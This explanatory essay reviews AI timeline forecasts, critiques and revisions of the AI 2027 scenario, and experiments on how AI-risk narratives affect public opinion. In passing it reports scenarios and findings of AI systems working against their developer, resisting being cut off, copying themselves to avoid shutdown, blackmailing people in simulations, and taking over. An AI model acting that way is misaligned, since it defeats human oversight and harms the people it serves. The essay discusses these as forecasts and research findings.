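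Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed on whether powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, would arrive this century. They disagreed about what would follow, and their dates for AI displacing people were 405 years apart. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fate of many large animals after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

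Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On the participants' estimates, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

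Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence, much like the third forecaster in the cascade, though conformity could also explain it.

The exercise was small, and the organisers chose people with strongly opposed views, who may be harder to move than most. It was funded by Open Philanthropy, which had a stake in the subject and whose staff recommended some of the concerned participants. But *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of researchers who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations said someone had changed their beliefs, while 24% said nobody had and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those collaborations could run an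 experiment, but no experiment can now test a forecast for 2100.

### Whose short-term forecasts were closer?

By September 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the specialists come out ahead on AI. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

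| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. The specialists had expected faster change in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and specialists working in their own fields were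 about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts, such as those about a mathematics test in 2025, and their estimates of long-run risks, such as extinction by 2100. The results therefore don't show which side is right in the larger dispute.

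Experts and superforecasters now give similar dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers its newer expert panel gave in April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of the person. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

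Since the summer of 2025, the superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts had. The panel doesn't have the same members as the 2022 tournament, so this doesn't show that individual sceptics changed their minds. But anyone who adopted a late date in 2023 because superforecasters were more doubtful about AI than specialists can no longer give that as a reason.

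## How was the AI 2027 scenario received?

*AI 2027* quickly found a large audience after Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander discuss it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Team members spoke at Harvard and OpenAI, and Kokotajlo appeared on shows as different as the New York Times' technology podcast and the conservative host Glenn Beck's programme. In May, Douthat (2025) interviewed him for the Times in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, which ran under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Lifland later said in AXRP's *50*, a podcast episode about the scenario, that the attention was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

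The best-known reader was probably Vice President JD Vance, though accounts of this vary. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that he read it, while Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, writes that he "claims to have read it". The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which summarises a Guardian article, says only that Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in a May 2025 interview, when he talked about an AI arms race with China.

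### Objections to particular steps

Many early critics took the scenario seriously and disputed one part of it. The technology writer Azeem Azhar thought American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15% to 17%. The AI Futures Project answered that the computing power used for the largest AI systems grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, 17% growth takes only about six weeks, so the tariffs would matter little unless they caused a recession.

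AI 2027 estimates that reaching superintelligence without AI's help would take about a hundred years of research, but in the scenario it takes about one. Steve Newman called this a bet against Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If AI made 95% of the research instant and the other 5% still went at human speed, the research would still take five years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that an AI better than the best people at every research task would leave no such 5%, except the time spent waiting for computers to run experiments. The dispute is therefore largely about how far better ideas can make up for scarce computing power, and in 2025 neither man had measurements that could settle it.

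Anton Leicht argued that AI companies would have to sell their products widely to keep investors paying, which would slow progress and provoke a public backlash. The authors thought that private demonstrations would keep investors paying through a takeoff lasting about a year. They pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a company valued at $30 billion without having made a product. But that answer depends on the takeoff being so short, and Leicht's objection is a good one if it takes five years.

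Some objections concerned the plot. In the hopeful ending, the company catches its AI, Agent-4, working against it and cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use. Wei Dai asked why such a capable system wouldn't resist. Kokotajlo called this a good objection that he had already considered. He had kept the scene because he thought Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or might not learn of the decision in time. He added that readers could take the objection as a reason to doubt the hopeful ending.

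The authors also offered to bet with sceptics. Diego Basch put up $100 at even odds that no AI would reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than the scenario Kokotajlo had written in 2021. In April 2028, Kulveit will either pay $800 or collect $100, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 89% sure of winning.

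### Marcus and the charge of fiction

Marcus objected to the whole document, calling it fiction made to look like science that uses narrative technique in place of forecasting. The scenario describes five AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, each far more capable than the last, but Marcus found no real explanation of how anyone builds them. Agent-2 improves because data centres full of its copies produce training data day and night. Agent-3 depends on "neuralese recurrence", a way for AI to reason in its own internal signals instead of written words, which nobody had yet made work well. The scene shifts to a briefing for the president at the point where a reader might expect to learn how Agent-3 works.

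He is right that the prose moves quickly past its weakest points. Nobody can describe in detail an invention that does not exist, so the authors had to argue from trends, and they put most of that argument in supplements. Marcus called the supplement on coding thoughtful, but he noticed that only one of its three forecasts gave superhuman coding at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2027, which he said the story never conveys.

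Marcus's attempt to put a number on the scenario is much weaker. He assumed that it requires eight unlikely events, gave each a 5% chance, treated them as independent and got a probability of about 4 in 100 billion. This is an extreme case of the multiple-stage fallacy. If the first event had a 5% chance and each later one had a 50% chance given those before it, the probability would be about 1 in 2,600, or ten million times higher. He was also calculating the chance of the story's darkest ending, in which pet-like creatures replace humanity, which is only one of many ways AI could become superhuman.

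Marcus made a better argument about delay. He wrote that if AI that is really good at AI research doesn't arrive by the end of 2025, everything after it will come later. That is a reason to expect later dates, as the authors themselves did. He was roughly right about 2025, since the authors later judged that AI was speeding up research less than in their scenario. But he also thought that such agents would probably remain demonstrations in need of debugging for years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that by February 2026, nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent was earning money at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

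### titotal and the timelines model

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the computer model behind AI 2027's date. The model forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Zvi wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that everyone agreed the critique was of high quality.

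One version of the model extended a trend measured by METR, the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time. METR defines the length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The authors gave a weight of about 45% to a curve on which each doubling of this length takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from tasks of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

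4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

If every doubling took 4.5 months, AI would complete ten doublings in 45 months and be able to do 256-hour tasks, or about six working weeks. On the accelerating curve, the task length becomes infinite in the same period. The starting task length doesn't affect that date, which depends only on the sum of the doubling times. Another critic, Peter Johnson, said that on this curve even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years.

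The AI Futures Project admitted that it had built this part quickly and roughly, but said that the curve applied only to recent AI. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* also defended the idea of an infinite length. The scale measures AI against people, so an AI that beat people at jobs of every length would have no upper limit on it. This is a reasonable argument that the trend must eventually bend upwards if AI is to surpass people at everything, but it doesn't show that the bend comes in the 2020s or that 10% is the right figure. The group conceded that its thinking had been underdeveloped.

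titotal also found that the model gave implausible results when run backwards to earlier years. The main cause was a bug in the code that calculated how much AI speeds up research. Fixing it moved the median date nine months later. When the group had dealt with all the problems that titotal and Johnson raised, and a few it had found itself, the median in this version, using Lifland's settings, had moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

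The answer from AI 2027's timelines model moved by more than two years when its authors corrected it, which is a good reason not to trust it much. The authors replied that they had never relied on the model alone, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition by itself. They also welcomed one of titotal's main points, that many different curves fit the past data and lead to very different futures. titotal concluded that people shouldn't base important decisions on models like this one, while the authors concluded that people should prepare for short timelines among other possibilities. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reader's reply, praised the critique but argued that titotal had aimed it at the few people who might be overreacting to AI rather than the many who were hardly reacting at all.

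titotal was largely right about the model, and the authors were right that its faults gave nobody grounds to rule out 2027. A broken argument for a date is not evidence for some other date.

### Readers who doubted the dates

Lifland said most of the attention was positive, including some from people who disagreed with the scenario but thought it worth reading or found parts of it valuable. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, said in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* that he did not accept the timeline but thought the project started important discussions about reducing the risks. Max Harms mostly liked the story, though he doubted that a single American company would lead or that China would clearly fall behind.

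The authors hoped that such readers would write their own scenarios, and ran a contest to encourage them. On AXRP, Lifland said he was disappointed by how little good work of this kind had appeared, given how many people had read *AI 2027*. titotal entered a story called "Slopworld" but said that it was not a forecast.

An early alternative scenario by a writer named Yitzi helps explain the dates in AI 2027. In it, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests slow the growth of computing power and push the takeoff into the next decade. The AI Futures Project agreed that this could happen. Suppose each of the three shocks has an independent 30% chance. A story made of the most likely events leaves out all three, because each one probably won't happen, but the chance that none of them happens is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. A story written this way will therefore usually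 have an earlier takeoff than its authors' median forecast.

### What the year in the title meant

The authors began the first draft in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, the year used in the title. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, and Lifland's median at publication was 2031. Lifland explained on AXRP that they kept the dates because shifting the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. By then the team regarded 2027 as the most likely year for the takeoff, or close to it.

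Few readers knew this, which caused trouble when the group released a new forecasting model at the end of December 2025. A week later, a Guardian story, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, began by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Independent reported the delay of a "doom timeline", with autonomous coding now due in the 2030s instead of 2027 and superintelligence in 2034. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer" in its headline. The worst account, Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), said he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, AI is only taking over programming at that point. Superintelligence arrives at the end of the year, and humanity dies out in 2030 in one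 of the two endings.

The AI Futures Project responded with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists three kinds of error in articles about its forecasts. Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old most likely year with a median, or with what the new model produced when every setting was at its median. Several also presented the forecast on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's settings and gave later dates.

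The choice of comparison makes a large difference to how far the forecast seems to have moved:

| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Superintelligence in the story, against the new figure in the press | End of 2027 | 2034 | More than 6 years |

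The newspapers were right that the authors had moved their dates later. The Independent even quoted Kokotajlo saying that his timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". But it gave no earlier median to compare with his new estimate of around 2030, so readers would naturally measure the change from 2027.

### How much was the title to blame?

Lifland thinks the name was one reason so many people focused on the date, more than the team had expected. Some readers fixed on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed to learn that it was not the authors' median. The format contributed too, because the story describes events month by month while the probabilities are in notes and supplements. Someone who reads only the story sees dates with no uncertainty attached.

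The AI Futures Project accepts part of the blame for the confusion between mode and median. It calls the comparison wrong but "tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. A careful journalist on a deadline in January could easily find the year 2027 and the new model's output, but would have had to search through old posts for the matching figures. The project seems at least as responsible for this error as the press.

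The other errors are harder to blame on the authors. The website stated beside the forecast that it used Lifland's settings, though the group has since made Kokotajlo's the default. The scenario's title also doesn't excuse dating the end of the world to April 2027. The authors may have been a little hard on the Guardian in accusing it of implying confidence. According to Antena 3's summary, the Guardian's article did say that 2027 was a "most likely" estimate and that some of the team expected later dates. But those details came well below a headline about the destruction of humanity, where fewer people would read them.

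### Grading the first year

A month later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, comparing its claims about 2025 with what happened. They gave each numerical prediction a pace score, where 1 means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%.

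Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The authors judged most of their descriptions of events to be on pace, including one of AI assistants that could order food or book travel but struggled to find regular users.

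The overall figure depends on how the predictions are counted. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which they considered fairer. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. They also had to choose which version of a prediction to score. The length of coding tasks that AI could do was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of their original model that matched the story, but only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which they had drawn incorrectly. The previous June, titotal had criticized that graph.

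A score of 65% implies a fairly short delay. The takeoff in the scenario runs through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors adjusted this range to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

### The forecasts move later, then earlier

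The authors changed their own forecasts several times while the press was following the scenario. They also changed which milestone they emphasised, so the rows below are not all comparable. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so useful that a company would rather rely on it alone for research than have the world's best human researchers without it.

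| Date | Progress compared with the scenario | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | "Somewhat slower" | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| February 2026 | About 65% of the pace | | | |
| April 2026 | | Automated coder | Late 2029 → mid-2028 | Early 2032 → mid-2030 |
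| July 2026 | About 75% of the pace | | | |
| August 2026 | 70% to 90% of the pace | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | AI-driven acceleration 5 months ahead | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 → 2027 | About 2030 → 2027 |

In July 2025, Lifland moved his median to a later date, partly because of corrections to the original model. He moved it later again in November because of early results from the new model. Kokotajlo's changes that year look smaller against his longer record. According to the AI Futures Project, his median had stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 since November 2020.

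In April 2026 the authors moved their dates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives METR's new measurements as one reason. Kokotajlo now thought the length of coding tasks AI could do was doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5. After being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, he also reduced the length of tasks he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from those that take a person three years to those that take one. On a steady trend, going from one-year to three-year tasks takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. So a good part of the change in his forecast came from revising what he thought the milestone requires.

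The press was slower to notice this move than the earlier ones. That spring the Observer told business readers that the authors had pushed AGI back to between 2029 and 2032, without mentioning that they had since moved their dates earlier. The range also seems to come from their old medians for an automated coder, since their January medians for AGI were around 2031 and 2035. Still, the article's main argument did not depend on the date. It argued that companies should not organise around when AGI arrives, because the AI they already had would keep disrupting them for years.

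*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made a smaller change in August and added new methods. The simplest starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI as without it, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast. The extra speed, measured as a multiple of the speed without AI, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Extrapolating revenue and task lengths gave similar dates. Lifland and his coauthors found this encouraging, though all the methods assume that recent growth will continue.

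In the same update, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland gave the same probabilities for June 2027 and October 2070. They said their forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so a government-imposed pause would not prove the forecasts wrong.

### The November update

The largest move came less than three months later, prompted by METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR based the estimate on an internal index that combines many test results. The index's yearly rise had gone from about 15 points to about 29 since October 2025, or 1.9 times the old rate. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, as METR guessed, it adds 0.72 (80% of 0.9), for a pace about 1.7 times the old one.

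Lifland and colleagues calculated that the scenario does not reach this level until five months later. In August, even the authors' most aggressive model forecast, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and now gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

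Although this measure is five months ahead of the scenario, in August the authors still put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. In February, AI's contribution to research had been one of the areas where reality lagged behind the scenario. Some of the change since then reflects better information, because METR had seen data inside Anthropic that outsiders lacked. The estimate is also uncertain. When METR tried other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the increase in pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and an increase of 1.1 times would give the authors little reason for surprise.

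凤凰网 said in its headline that Kokotajlo had changed his tune, much as British newspapers had in January, when he was moving the other way. The article itself was careful to say that the 80% was METR's subjective guess and that the public report left out key evidence. Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but thought it went somewhat too far. Other readers were unsure what the warnings meant. After Lifland wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee pointed out that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean something much milder.

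In January the authors had objected to articles that made them sound sure about 2027, but their own headline in November did the same by saying it looked as though the intelligence explosion would happen "in 2027 after all". The text below the headline uses the word "likely" and gives ranges, but most people who saw the headline will not have read that far.

### What a new date says about the old forecast

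Much of the coverage in January treated the later dates as an admission that the scenario had been wrong. A revision can correct a mistake in the original forecast, but it can also reflect new evidence. The bug that titotal found was already in the code in April 2025, so correcting it showed that the original forecast was earlier than its own assumptions justified. METR's report on Anthropic did not exist at that time, so leaving it out was not a mistake. Readers need to know the reason for a revision to judge the original forecast by it, and few news stories explain it.

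A forecaster who uses evidence well may change direction often. If Kokotajlo had known in January 2026 that his median would be earlier by April, he should have moved it in January. Good forecasters should therefore be unable to predict which way their next revision will go, and one who revised in the same direction every time would look more suspicious. Kokotajlo's changes were also large. His median for AGI moved about two and a half years later in nine months, and he had reversed most of that by the end of 2026. Anyone who used only his latest median was relying on a number that could easily move by a year or two at the next update.

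The authors' return to 2027 doesn't show that their original model was right. Its forecast of a superhuman coder in August 2027 depended partly on a bug, and correcting the model moved the date to November 2029. The authors later returned to 2027 because of evidence to which their newer model had assigned a very low probability. If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, the scenario's most famous date will have been about right, partly for reasons the authors did not have when they wrote it.

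A 2027 without AGI would also count less against the original scenario than many people will assume. In early 2026, after the later dates had made headlines, Lifland believed that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which means an 80% chance that it wouldn't. The November 2026 update puts the chance of no AGI by then at only 35% to 65%, so it should lose the most credibility if AGI doesn't arrive.

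## Do AI timelines and scenarios change what people think or do?

*AI 2027* drew a large audience, but visitor numbers don't show how many readers changed their minds or behavior. Researchers have run several experiments that can measure such changes, using short forecasts and warnings about AI. A scenario may also have effects without convincing the public, if investors, officials or AI companies react to it.

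### The same forecast with three dates

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about AI when they hear that it is coming soon. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The date given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group got no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated several policies.

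Forecasts with earlier dates did not generally increase people's concern about job loss or their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Taken together, people who had read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

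In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss when each forecast was considered separately. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a warning about the next two years. Suppose a 30-year-old plans to retire in 2061 and sees a 20% chance that AI will take her job before then. If she gives the 2060 forecast a 30% chance of being right, and otherwise keeps her old estimate, her estimate rises to 44%. If she gives the 2026 forecast a 5% chance, it rises to 24%. If this explanation is right, the 2060 forecast should raise worry among young workers but not among people near retirement.

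It could also be luck. If the four groups were about the same size, each had about 610 people, and a comparison of two such groups would miss a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations more than half the time. The effect of one date can therefore be statistically significant while a similar effect of another date is not. The pooled result is more reliable because it includes more people.

The forecasts also relied on what experts expect, which may not persuade many people. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* compared arguments for AI risk in an informal survey in 2024, and the appeal to expert opinion did worst.

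### Psychological distance

Menon and Zhang drew their prediction from construal level theory, which holds that people picture distant events in general terms and close ones in concrete detail. An event can be distant because it is far away in time or space, happens to people unlike oneself, or is unlikely. For example, someone moving abroad in ten years might think about a new life, but a week before the move they might think about packing boxes. Moving the forecast arrival of AI from 2060 to 2026 should therefore make unemployment easier to picture. Many campaigners assume that people who can picture a danger will want something done about it.

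The experiment gives little support to that chain of reasoning, but it doesn't refute the theory. An early date brings AI closer in time but may also make it seem less likely, which the theory counts as another kind of distance, so the two effects could cancel out. A date alone also gives a nurse no details to picture, such as which parts of her work AI would do first.

Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts, or whether they thought AI's economic benefits would make up for lost jobs. They questioned each person only once, so they can't say whether a forecast has a delayed effect, for instance when someone reads a forecast about 2026 and later sees AI do part of their job. Participants answered 16 months after ChatGPT appeared, when far fewer people than now had watched AI do skilled work.

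### Stories about one's own life

A personal story can make a risk feel closer when a date does not. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed this for two topics other than AI.

 

Their system asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which some event has happened to them. One AI program writes the opening, another predicts how the event would affect that person, a third turns the effects into a plot, and a fourth offers phrases as the person types. In the experiment on science funding, participants spent about six minutes writing about a medical appointment that was 14 months away because the government had cut grants for training specialists.

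Ashkinaze and colleagues compared these people with two other groups. One read a story by an expert on the same subject, and the other used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The differences below are in standard deviations:

| Subject | Compared with | Risk felt closer by | Policy support higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding (1,007 people) | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
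| | Irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Cyberattacks on satellites (894 people) | Expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| | Irrelevant writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

A difference of 0.36 means that the average person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the risk than about 64% of those who read the expert's story. This effect was almost the same for science funding and satellite security, but the effect on policy support was several times larger for satellite security. People who already knew something about science funding hardly changed their views on it, while those who knew little changed theirs more. Many people had probably never thought about satellite security, so they had fewer settled opinions that would limit the effect.

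The measurements may explain some of the gap. After the first experiment, the team replaced its two policy questions with seven sliders, partly so that people who already supported a policy had room to support it more. The expert's story is also an imperfect comparison. For science funding, it was about a girl whose cancer was cured, so it differed from the personal stories in its events as well as in whose life it described.

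If the result carries over to AI, an accountant might feel closer to a story about her own firm in 2029 than to one about OpenBrain. But the story about her firm would be no more likely to come true, and the forecaster would know least about the details that made it feel close.

### Reading and hearing about the danger

Reading warnings about AI can shift some opinions in a single sitting. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 people read excerpts from three published pieces: an overview of catastrophic risks, a news article about Geoffrey Hinton's fears, and an Anthropic report on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations. Afterwards, they were more negative about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed.

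This comparison had no control group, and the questions about safety testing differed before and after the reading, so some of that change may come from the questions. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable. The rest of the study compared neutral articles that described AI in human terms, as something that thinks and decides, with versions that avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference among 718 people, so a text's claims may matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms.

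*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with control groups, involving 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a threat to humanity. In two of the experiments, this raised their rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They still worried more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about catastrophe, and the headlines did not consistently reduce those worries. This is fairly good evidence that headlines, at least, do not distract people from present harms in the way critics often say doom scenarios do.

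In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 89 audience members answered the same questions before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and stayed the same for 54.

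Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved up and none moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, two moved down and none moved up. Newcomers had the most to learn from the talk but were also the least able to spot what it left out. These figures are weak evidence about the general public, since the audience had chosen to attend and already put the risk at about even. The comparison leaves out about half the people in the room, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also helped write the study.

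None of these texts was a story with dated events that followed AI from the present to superintelligence, and no published experiment appears to have given people a complete AI scenario. A good experiment would randomly assign people to read *AI 2027*, an equally detailed story of slow progress, a one-page summary of the argument, or nothing, and would question them again some months later. Until someone does this, claims that *AI 2027* frightened or persuaded its readers rely on those readers' own accounts.

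### From opinions to petitions

Menon and Zhang's forecasts did not change which policies people wanted, but political statements about AI can. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, and gave most of them one of three invented political statements. The optimistic one predicted new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one said the future was uncertain. None gave a date. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

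Each statement also promised policies to match its prediction, such as protection for workers. This may be why the statements changed policy views when the forecasts had not. Someone who reads only that AI will take jobs by 2030 still has to work out what the government should do. *AI 2027* likewise left its recommendations for a later publication, *AI 2040*.

Battiston and colleagues also tested whether people would act. About 43% said they would sign a petition on AI, and the survey then gave them a link to a real one on Change.org. Only about 3% of the whole sample signed, so stated intentions alone would have greatly overstated AI's strength as a political cause. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered the share who said they were willing to sign by about three points.

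### Forecasts that change their own odds

A forecast about people, unlike one about an eclipse, can affect what it predicts, because people may read it and act on it. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it helps cause the event, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money. It is self-defeating if publishing it helps prevent the event, as when a warning of heavy traffic leads drivers to take other roads.

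A forecaster who expects to be believed has to allow for the effect of her forecast on what happens. Suppose the chance of an AI arms race would be 60% if she said nothing, and that for every 10 points of probability she announces, officials take action that cuts the real chance by 5 points. Announcing 60% would lower the real chance to 30%, making her forecast too high, while announcing 30% would lower it only to 45%, making her forecast too low. Only a forecast of 40% would stay correct, because the officials' response would cut the chance by 20 points, from 60% to 40%.

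Now suppose that her warnings make things worse. The chance would be 20% if she said nothing, and every 10 percentage points in her forecast would add 5, because each government hears that the other is about to race. Again, 40% is the only forecast that stays correct once she announces it, since 20 + 20 = 40. So an accurate forecast of 40% could have cut the risk by a third or doubled it. Checking her calibration would not show which, because that depends on what the risk would have been if she had said nothing.

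A successful warning can also look like a mistaken forecast. If officials respond to a forecast that a race is 60% likely and the race never starts, critics will probably count the forecast as a failed prediction. But any forecaster can claim afterwards that a warning worked, so the claim means little without signs that people acted on the warning.

There is hardly any direct evidence on the direction in which AI scenarios shift people's views or actions. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot in which 42 readers of an online forum estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first considered an imaginary crisis, and this group tended to give higher estimates, but 38% of the group also chose to authorise a military strike in the crisis. The sample is too small for either result to be strong evidence,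 and the estimates were guesses about what governments would do, so they don't show how a scenario would affect governments' own decisions.

### Does *AI 2027* encourage a race?

An official who believes the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, in which a Chinese rival is close behind, might conclude that America should go faster. Other critics worry that the scenario makes disaster seem inevitable and hides how much people can still do, which could discourage readers from trying to prevent it.

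In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, the journalist Jasmine Sun raised with Kokotajlo the criticism that *AI 2027* could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. She described two ways this might happen. Technology companies sometimes build things they have seen in dystopian fiction, and a model trained on internet text might learn from *AI 2027* that AI systems take over.

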